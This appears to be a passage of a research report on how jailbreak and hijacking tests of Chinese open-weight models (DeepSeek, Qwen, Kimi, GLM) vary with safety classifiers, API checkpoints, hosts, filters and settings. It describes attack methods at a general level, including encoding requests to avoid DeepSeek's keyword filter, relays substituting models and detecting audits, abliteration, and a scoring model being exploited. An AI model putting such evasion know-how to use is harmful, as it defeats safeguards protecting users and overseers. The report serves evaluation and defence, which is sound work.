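The same replies could thus yield an attack success rate of 7% or 64%. YuFeng-XGuard comes close to the right total only because its false alarms roughly cancel out the unsafe replies it misses. The highest accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 80% for a scorer that labelled every reply safe. Qwen3Guard can also label a reply disputed. The table counts those replies as safe, and counting them as unsafe would raise Qwen3Guard's reported rate from 15% to 24%.

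All seven classifiers missed most of the unsafe acrostic replies. On acrostics that the model had to write, none caught more than 14% of the unsafe replies. On three role-play attacks, PolyGuard instead flagged almost every safe reply.

Some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as harmful. YuFeng-XGuard classified the smoking translation as safe, and many people would agree. People also seem to find Chinese replies harder to judge. When native speakers labelled samples of 100 replies per language for Atil and colleagues, agreement was 0.76 for Chinese and 0.86 for English, where 1 is perfect.

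Companies can also use these classifiers to block unsafe replies, so the results matter for filtering as well as scoring. Under these Chinese attacks, Llama Guard 4 would have let through 57% of the replies with unsafe reference labels, and Qwen3Guard between 40% and 55%, depending on how the host handled disputed replies.

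## Which model was tested: versions, hosts, filters and settings

Two tests of "DeepSeek" can disagree even when they use the same requests, attacks and scorer, because one name can stand for different systems:

- The developer may have replaced the model behind the name.
- Two hosts may run the same weights with different software, at different numerical precision, or with a different chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into the single text a model reads.
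- Filters may be on in one test and off in the other.
- The testers may have chosen different settings, such as the system prompt, the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), the reasoning mode or the length limit.

### One API name, seven models

API customers send a model name with each request, and the developer can point that name at a new model at any time. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists the date of each such switch for the company's two general model names. DeepSeek's *Important Update* (2025), an e-mail to developers, adds that V3.1 was a single model with both the reasoning and non-reasoning abilities that the two names had stood for.

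| From | deepseek-chat | deepseek-reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | – |
| 20 January 2025 | V3 | R1 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | R1 |
| 28 May 2025 | V3-0324 | R1-0528 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | V3.1, thinking on |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | V3.1-Terminus, thinking on |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | V3.2-Exp, thinking on |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | V3.2, thinking on |
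| 24 April 2026 | V4 Flash | V4 Flash, thinking on |

Each name pointed to seven successive checkpoints in about a year and a half. A tester who used "deepseek-chat" from 20 September to 1 October 2025 would have tested three of them and might have reported a single figure for all three. In April 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would discontinue both names on 24 July.

DeepSeek has also changed the models behind the more specific names that replaced them. It gave "deepseek-v4-flash" a new checkpoint on 31 July 2026 and has routed that name to V4.1 Flash since 10 September. It changed the model behind "deepseek-v4-pro" on 13 August, and the one behind "deepseek-flash", a name introduced in September for V4.1 Flash, on 17 October. Going by the log up to 13 November, customers can still call two of these models from DeepSeek itself, V4.1-Flash-1017 and V4 Pro 0813. Anyone who wants to repeat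 a test of R1, V3.1 or V3.2 must find another host or run the weights themselves.

FAR.AI published the best-known result for V4 Pro, success rates of 98% to 100%, in *Security Stress Test* in May, so it applies to the April checkpoint. The same prompts sent to the same API and model name would now reach a different model. Concordia AI tested the August checkpoint, so its findings and FAR.AI's apply to different weights.

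The log's entries list gains in coding, mathematics and tool use but no refusal or jailbreak results, so customers can't tell from it whether a switch made the model safer. The July update to V4 Flash kept the model's architecture and size and changed only its post-training, the stage where developers usually teach a model to refuse. Robustness can differ greatly between versions, even when they are released on the same day, as DeepSeek's V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale were. Tong and colleagues found that role-play attacks worked about five times as often on V3.2-Speciale as on V3.2.

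Closed American models can also change while keeping the same name. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI put a new model behind "chat-latest" on 24 November and will keep updating it.

### The same weights on different hosts

A host may quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. FP16 uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses eight and INT4 uses four. Relay services such as OpenRouter sit between the customer and the host. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) explains that the customer names a model and the relay decides which provider answers.

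Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a check of whether a host serves the released weights. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each. For any two replies to the same prompt, let $k$ be the number of positions at which they have the same token, and let $\bar{k}$ be its average over many pairs. The test statistic is

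$$\bar{k}_{\text{host, host}} + \bar{k}_{\text{copy, copy}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{host, copy}}.$$

If the host runs the same model in the same way, mixed pairs match about as often as pairs from one source, and the statistic is close to zero. Suppose two replies from the host match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the trusted copy also match at 12, and a mixed pair matches at 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether chance could produce a 6, the tester draws both sets of replies from the trusted copy many times and counts how often the statistic is 6 or higher.

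In simulations, the test caught the typical alteration, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. If all 31 had served those weights unaltered, the test would have flagged one or two by mistake. Some services' replies differed more from the original model's than a different model's replies would have.

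Another method needs only one reply per prompt from the host. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares that reply with many from a local copy of the model. According to *DiFR* (2025), testers usually generate 100 local replies and score every reply by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens. If the host runs the same model, its reply's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores.

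A detectable difference does not necessarily mean that the host is cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) argues that honest providers have no single standard way to serve a model, so its test allows for legitimate differences and checks only for a substituted model. On 26 honest services for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, the test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. When one reply in ten came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. This improves on the output-based checks in an earlier study cited by *Broken on Arrival* (2026), which were unreliable against partial substitution.

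A relay that uses a different model for one reply in ten could badly distort a jailbreak test. Suppose the advertised model always refuses a request and the substitute always complies. A single try succeeds 10% of the time. If the relay makes that one-in-ten choice independently for each try, at least one of ten tries succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

The model name returned with a reply doesn't prove which model produced it. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) warns that a host can return the requested name whatever model it ran, and that it could also detect an audit and send those requests to the right model.

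### Does precision change refusals?

A host that quantizes a model may change how often the model refuses. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that INT4 quantization raised both the rate of deception and the share of requests fulfilled on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. Scores for following ordinary instructions stayed high at every precision tested, so a customer who tried only ordinary tasks could miss the change.

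*Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes strengthened refusals instead of weakening them, so nobody can adjust a published rate for a different numerical precision without retesting the model.

*Jagged Robustness* used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its scorer. If the researchers accessed it through DeepSeek's API, which of several models scored each run depended on the date. API names that point to different models over time are therefore a problem for scorers as well as for the models under test.

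### Moonshot's checks on hosts of Kimi

Moonshot AI has published checks of the companies that serve its models, including *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which covers tool use. It sends a set of conversations to each host and compares when the model calls a tool there with when it does so through Moonshot's own API.

In Moonshot's check on 15 November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on the company's standard service, 1,984 on its faster one and 1,703 on Fireworks, an American host. The model made 13% fewer calls on Fireworks than on the standard service, though its calls there were correctly formatted. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of the check, uses 2,000 conversations, which it describes as half of the original set. If Moonshot ran all 4,000, the model called a tool in 49% of them on the standard service and 43% on Fireworks. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce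 a gap that large, though failed requests could explain some of it.

Two hosts could make the same number of calls but in different conversations, so the check also includes an F1 score for how well each host's decisions match the official ones.

A hijacked agent usually needs a tool to do what the attacker wants. If a model calls tools less often on one host, it could therefore look more resistant in hijacking tests when it is only less able to complete its tasks.

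The chat template can cause such problems by itself. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's tool-calling results using vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. It advises people to use copies of Kimi K2 with templates from after a particular correction. So two testers could download "Kimi K2" on different days and get identical weights with different templates.

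Moonshot later released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that users had reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, and that many of these scores came from hosts or testers using the wrong settings. In response, Moonshot made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely words. But it also found widespread differences between third-party hosts and its own service.

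The new set has six parts. One checks that the host enforces the right settings, and the others cover reading text in images, answering questions about images, long mathematical solutions, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test is AIME 2025, on which the official API scores 98.4. Moonshot AI chose it partly because quantization can cause damage that shows in long answers but not in short ones. Running the whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

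None of the six parts tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, so a host could pass them all and still serve a version of Kimi that refuses less often than Moonshot's own.

### Three choices of host and filter

CAISI ran downloaded weights of GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. It chose the FP8 version over FP16 because a listing on OpenRouter suggested that Z.ai serves FP8 to its own users. It followed Z.ai's recommendations for the system prompt, temperature, length limit and reasoning. It warned that results through the developers' APIs might differ, especially on safeguards.

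FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API for *Security Stress Test*. The results show what a paying customer could get from DeepSeek in May 2026, including the effect of any filter DeepSeek applied, but not what the weights would do without one. This matters little for FAR.AI's attacks, which almost always worked anyway. However, the plain requests were all refused, and a filter, rather than the model, could have blocked some of them.

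DeepSeek's app and its API may also have had different safeguards. On 13 November 2026, DeepSeek announced that it was opening several of the app's functions to API customers, including a safety check that reviews the model's input and output. Customers have to switch the check on, and DeepSeek tells those who serve the public to do so. API results with the check off may therefore not apply to the app, and future testers need to report whether it was on.

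*aiXamine* left providers' filters on because, as Deniz and colleagues put it, "that is what users encounter". This made no difference for most open-weight models, which the group ran on its own servers. The exception was R1-0528, which the group classed with the closed models and accessed through OpenRouter, although its weights are public.

Deniz and colleagues write that they used official APIs through OpenRouter, and they last evaluated R1-0528 on 10 November, apparently in 2025. By then, the general model names in DeepSeek's own API had pointed to V3.2-Exp for six weeks, so another company was probably serving R1-0528. The paper doesn't give the precision or filters used. The model's low jailbreak scores may still be accurate, but they apply to the copy that host served.

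CAISI's method is the best of the three for comparing open-weight models, because the tester controls everything between the weights and the reply. FAR.AI's method is more useful for a company about to buy API access, provided the company repeats the test whenever the model changes.

### What reproducing a benchmark score proves

Testers who run the weights themselves may set them up wrongly. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. For its capability test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it made the same check with GPQA-Diamond alone.

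The check can catch serious mistakes in the set-up, because these can affect the scores. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on other mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Matching scores also suggest that FP8 did little damage to the model's ability in science and mathematics.

Scores on these two benchmarks don't show whether the model refuses as it should, because neither benchmark contains harmful requests. *Jagged Robustness* found that a model could keep following ordinary instructions while its refusals weakened. An abliterated model, whose refusals have been edited out, might well pass a science test and fail only on harmful requests.

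CAISI could not have run the same check on refusals, because Z.ai published no refusal scores to reproduce. A tester could instead compare hosts using the method of Gao and colleagues, which works with any prompts, including harmful ones, to see whether an API responds to a study's requests in the same way as the downloaded weights. For a jailbreak study, this would be more informative than another mathematics score.

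### Settings chosen by the tester

Deniz and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and a limit of 2,048 tokens for nearly every test, whereas CAISI used the settings each Chinese developer recommended. Shared settings keep test conditions the same, but they may suit some models badly. For example, Moonshot's API didn't accept a temperature of 0 for a Kimi model in thinking mode, and Moonshot allowed up to 98,304 tokens in its own mathematics test.

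At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable next token. A harmful answer that it gives only 10% of the time at a normal temperature would probably never appear in such a test, but an attacker could get it by trying repeatedly at the normal temperature. But a higher temperature doesn't always help the attacker. In the search by Ren and colleagues, character changes worked better at 0.3 than at 0.7.

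Since August 2026, DeepSeek has offered three levels of reasoning effort for its V4 models, so "reasoning on" no longer fully describes the setting either. CAISI used the maximum level for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, while Yang and colleagues switched reasoning off.

### Reported and missing test conditions

In the table, "unstated" means that the study doesn't give the detail. The table includes the tests by Yang and colleagues and by Gray Swan for comparison.

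| Test | Checkpoint | Host and filters | Settings | Scorer | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, FP8 | Own servers, no added filters | Developer's recommendations, maximum reasoning | Unnamed models for harmful requests | Best of 30 or 31 public attacks, plus a search for hijacking |
| *Security Stress Test* | DeepSeek V4 Pro, version date unstated | DeepSeek's API, filters unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
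| Deniz and colleagues, R1 | R1-0528 | OpenRouter, final host unstated, filters on | Temperature 0, 2,048 tokens | gpt-oss-120b | One reply per test prompt |
| Deniz and colleagues, Qwen | Qwen3.5, several sizes | Own servers | Temperature 0, 2,048 tokens | gpt-oss-120b | One reply per test prompt |
| Ren and colleagues | "DeepSeek" | Unstated | Temperature 0.3 or 0.7, limit of 256 or 512 | Rules, including refusal phrases and length | 25 to 200 queries per run |
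| Gray Swan competition | DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 VL 235B | Filters off at Gray Swan's request | Reasoning off except for Kimi | A program in most scenarios | No fixed limit |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B, MiniMax-M2.5 | External filters off | Reasoning off | Votes by three models, with review | One reply per query |

When testers don't specify which version of a model they used, the publication date can sometimes identify it. FAR.AI doesn't date its V4 Pro checkpoint, but DeepSeek's API offered only one version of the model before August. Cisco published its test of R1 on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the model's release and months before R1-0528, so it must have tested the original.

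Ren and colleagues give the exact temperature and query budget but call the model only "DeepSeek", without an API name or the dates of the runs. Their 18.9% success rate per query could belong to any of several checkpoints, so nobody can use it to tell whether DeepSeek's models have become safer.

### What open weights make repeatable

A downloaded checkpoint does not change, so researchers can rerun an old test on the same model years later. The replies may not match word for word, because small differences in hardware and software can change which token comes next, but the attack success rates should agree within sampling error. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as the precision or a filter, and measure the effect on the attack success rate.

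Researchers can't repeat a test on a closed model once its provider has replaced it, and they can't check the provider's claims against released weights. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an API's current replies with its earlier ones, which can reveal a change only if someone saved the earlier replies. In a comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5, the GLM-5.2 tests will therefore remain repeatable for longer. Closed Chinese models, such as Qwen3-Max, have the same problem as GPT-5.5.

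Cost limits who can repeat a test. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most researchers will have to rent servers or trust a host to run the model.

Repeating a test also requires access to the requests and the scorer. CAISI's hijacking scenarios and harmful requests are private, so an outsider with the same GLM-5.2 weights can't repeat its tests. By contrast, Deniz and colleagues released their data, configurations and scoring scripts, and their main scorer, gpt-oss-120b, is an open-weight model. Anyone with enough hardware can rerun their jailbreak tests of Qwen3.5 with the same model and scorer.

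## What developers report and what has not been tested

A developer can test a model before anyone else has it, with and without filters. Chinese developers differ widely in how much they publish from such tests. DeepSeek gave detailed jailbreak results for R1, including unfavorable ones. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results on GLM-5.2's safeguards or its resistance to agent hijacking.

### DeepSeek's own test of R1

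In September 2025 Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The main text rates R1's safety as "moderate", comparable with GPT-4o's, and puts the figures in a supplement. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a full safety report. DeepSeek must have finished that report after it released the model in January 2025, because the report uses leaderboard scores from April.

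DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. For the jailbreak test, it combined these questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak texts. GPT-4o classified each reply as safe, unsafe or a bare rejection. On a sample of the questions without jailbreak texts, GPT-4o's verdicts matched human verdicts more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek changed GPT-4o's instructions for the jailbreak test and reports no separate human check of those verdicts.

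The table gives percentages of replies. "Filter" means the system that DeepSeek runs around the model in its own service.

| Model | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
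| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

The 85.9% figure is strong evidence that R1's trained refusals were weak, because DeepSeek had no reason to exaggerate the problem. It also seems to be the success rate of an average jailbreak text, since DeepSeek paired questions and texts at random. Cisco's 100% comes from a test that allowed many tries per request.

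The Nature paper's comparison of R1 with GPT-4o is fair for plain questions, where the two models are about three points apart. Under jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe responses nearly three times as often, although any filters OpenAI was running would have helped GPT-4o. The main text acknowledges that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that R1's reasoning ability makes such plans more workable.

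DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, so comparing them helps test Cisco's suggestion that reasoning training damaged R1's safeguards. R1 did far worse here, but V3 did worse than R1 under jailbreaks in the tests by Ying and colleagues. The two models' training also differed in ways other than reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1 for safety using a scoring model that had learned from 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. However, it used rewards of this general kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says it limited them because more steps with such rewards could teach the model to exploit the scoring.

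Part of the gap between R1 and V3 may also come from the judge reading R1's reasoning as well as its final answer. On HarmBench requests without a jailbreak or a filter, V3 had a safety score of 67 and R1 had 35, but R1's score rose to 58 when its reasoning was hidden. Much of the unsafe text on that test was therefore in the reasoning and not in the final answer. Someone who can read the reasoning can still use that text, but a tester who scores only final answers would give the same model a much higher safety score.

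DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, but these make up only a quarter of HarmBench's text requests. If DeepSeek used the full set, R1 could have failed every copyright question and still scored 75.

Cisco's test, which also drew its requests from HarmBench, lacked a no-attack baseline, but the same result can be used to estimate one. If Cisco's 50 requests were typical of the set, R1 would have answered between 21 and 33 of them without any attack, depending on whether its reasoning counts as part of the answer. Cisco's sample may have had a smaller share of copyright questions than the full set, which would lower this estimate.

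### How DeepSeek's filter works

The filter first compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, which checks the reply against eleven safety standards, and the system can then withdraw the reply. Some of the standards go beyond what most safety tests count as harm, including one on compliance with local policies and another on help in getting around network restrictions.

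The earlier formula for filtered rates, $w(1-f)$, gives the share of unsafe replies that the filter removed. For R1 under jailbreaks,

$$f = 1-\frac{4.3}{85.9} \approx 0.95,$$

while for plain questions the share was only 66%. The pattern for V3 was similar, at 94% and 70%. DeepSeek doesn't explain why the filter did better on jailbreaks. Jailbreak texts may contain more of the listed keywords, and the instructions to the reviewing model specifically warn it about manipulation.

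An attacker who encodes a request or avoids the listed words might never trigger the review. DeepSeek's test doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the filter, so the 4.3% rate applies only to the collection of texts the company assembled. The filter also raised R1's rejection rate on the plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. All of those questions were about risky subjects, so the test doesn't show how often the filter would block a harmless question.

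API customers may not have had this protection, since DeepSeek did not offer them its app's safety check until November 2026. The 4.3% is therefore a poor guide to the result a company would get by building on DeepSeek's API or running the weights itself. DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 to the public to add a similar filter.

The safety report also covers 50 languages, using 9,330 questions without jailbreaks. R1 scored about 74 out of 100 without the filter and 86 with it, compared with 88 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 75 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. A model that rejected everything would have scored 80, more than R1 scored without its filter.

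None of this tests agent hijacking. The Nature paper says R1 couldn't use tools, which probably explains the omission, but CAISI later built agents on R1-0528 and hijacked them.

### What later releases came with

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report for the next major generation, has sections on Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but its table of contents lists none on safety. The safety assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI later covered the August version of V4 Pro.

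CAISI's finding about GLM-5.2 covers only what Z.ai published, so Z.ai may have run safety tests without publishing the results. It did advertise the model as the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests.

Other developers do publish robustness results for their open-weight models. The Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, tested each model in its *K2-Horizon* family on 88 sets of English safety tasks and scored 16,458 replies per model. It also ran the same tests on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The 311 agent tasks used to test the family include openly malicious requests, planted instructions and requests that escalate over several rounds.

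The Western developers Google DeepMind, Reflection AI and OpenAI have also published unflattering results for their own systems. Their tests used different attacks, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. But the tests include adaptive attacks and hijacking, which DeepSeek's report on R1 does not.

DeepSeek's table also helps separate the effects of filters from those of training. CAISI tested Chinese models without filters and American models with them. DeepSeek tested its own models with and without filters, and American models with any filters their providers used. Testing the American models without filters would complete the comparison.

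DeepSeek concludes from its table that open models face a more severe jailbreak problem because they have no filter when people run them locally. R1's result fits that explanation, but Qwen2.5-72B, which is also open-weight, did about as well as GPT-4o.

### Which kinds of test each family has had

The table shows which model families have been through each of six kinds of test. Each filled cell gives one checkpoint and who tested it. A dash means that none of the studies discussed so far covers that combination, though others might. The table includes two American open-weight families, Llama and gpt-oss, for comparison.

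| Family | Single-turn jailbreak | Multi-turn | Agent hijacking | Chinese | Image input | Skilled human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (FAR.AI) | V4.1 Flash (Reflection AI) | V4.1 Flash (Kurakin) | V3.2 (Yang) | – | V3.1 (Gray Swan) |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B (Deniz) | Qwen3-32B (Cisco) | Qwen3 VL (Gray Swan) | Qwen3.5-397B (Yang) | Qwen3 VL, screen tasks only (Gray Swan) | Qwen3 VL (Gray Swan) |
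| Kimi | K2.6 (CAISI) | K3 (Reflection AI) | K3 (Kurakin) | K2.5 (Yang) | – | K2 Thinking (Gray Swan) |
| GLM | GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | GLM-5.3 (Reflection AI) | GLM-5.3 (Kurakin) | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss | 120b (Deniz) | 20b (Cisco) | – | – | – | – |
| Llama | Llama 4 Scout (Deniz) | Llama 3.3 70B (Cisco) | – | Llama 3.1 70B (Atil) | – | – |

Five cells are empty for the Chinese families: image input for DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, and both Chinese-language attacks and skilled human attackers for GLM. The American rows have even more empty cells, but this is weak evidence about American models in general, because most of these studies were included for their findings on Chinese models.

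The lack of image-based tests matters most for Kimi. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes a model with built-in vision, so an attacker could put instructions in a picture or screenshot that K3 reads. DeepSeek V3.1 can't read images, so it can't be attacked this way. The only relevant test, in the Gray Swan competition, had Qwen3 VL operate a computer screen, and it involved hijacking, not jailbreaks.

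Some filled cells are based on very little evidence. All three entries for skilled human attackers come from that one competition, which tested 2025 models only for hijacking. Kimi's Chinese-language entry comes from a single study. Its results for Kimi-K2.5 were far worse than those in *ForesightSafety Bench*, so a second test in Chinese would be especially useful.

The six columns also leave out models with modified weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that testers need to evaluate open models after harmful tampering as well as in their released form. Further training can remove a model's refusals even if the released version is relatively safe, and people have already made thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled this way. A tester could run the same black-box attacks on such a model as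 on the original.

### Models released since August 2026

Outside groups were quick to test several of the newest models. Concordia AI assessed V4 Pro 0813 and GLM-5.3, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI both attacked GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and FAR.AI reported a jailbreak of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

*ReSI* (2026), a paper on improving model safety, also evaluates GLM-5.3. It lists the sampling settings for each model and allows replies of 32,768 tokens, or twice that if a reply gets cut off. With these limits, a model is much less likely to run out of tokens while reasoning than with the 2,048 that *aiXamine* allowed.

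A paper can evaluate a new model without testing its robustness. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro in a team that had to choose a landing site for an aircraft. The model failed all six runs, though nobody was trying to attack it. In the published example, it never requested information it needed from a teammate, and the aircraft went to a flooded runway.

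### Why the gaps exist

Testers have documented a few of the obstacles to testing. Kimi K3's hosting set-up limited UK AISI and CAISI to a few cyber tests in July 2026. Moonshot had promised on its product site to release the weights by 27 July, eleven days after the model's launch (Kimi, 2026). The institutes' August update still included no jailbreak or hijacking tests, so early access problems may not fully explain why those tests are missing.

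Letting outsiders use a model for a short period before releasing its weights could still be valuable. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing open models in stages, so that developers can change the safeguards while they still control every copy. Moonshot's plan allowed at most eleven days for this.

Overloaded services are another documented obstacle to testing. In its V4 report, DeepSeek left some results for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 blank because their APIs were too busy to respond. It also dropped GPT-5.4 from its tests on very long texts because so many queries failed, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese services. These tests measured ability, and adaptive attacks can need far more queries. Google DeepMind's search, for example, allowed up to 32,000 tries per model, 320 for each of 100 scenarios.

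Moonshot released a new version of Kimi every nine to thirteen weeks between September 2025 and July 2026. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), a study of machine-written text, dates K2-0905 to 4 September 2025, K2.5 to 27 January 2026, K2.6 to 20 April and K3 to 16 July. K2 Thinking came out in November 2025. CAISI took five weeks to publish its evaluation of K2 Thinking, and K2.5 replaced that model less than seven weeks after the evaluation appeared. This suggests that a slower academic study could easily come out after the model it tested has been replaced.

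K3 is probably too large for some groups to test. It uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but a server running the model normally has to keep all of them in memory. At four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which is more than the memory of eight H200 processors, the type CAISI used for GLM-5.2. Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have tested K3, so its size is more likely to stop a university group than a large company.

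Explanations for why developers publish so little are mostly guesswork. They may worry that a high attack success rate would bring bad press, whereas a good coding score attracts customers. They may also think that whoever hosts the model is responsible for filters once the weights are public. Testers have paid more attention to DeepSeek than to GLM, perhaps because DeepSeek is better known, and groups that work in English may lack people who can write convincing attacks in Chinese.
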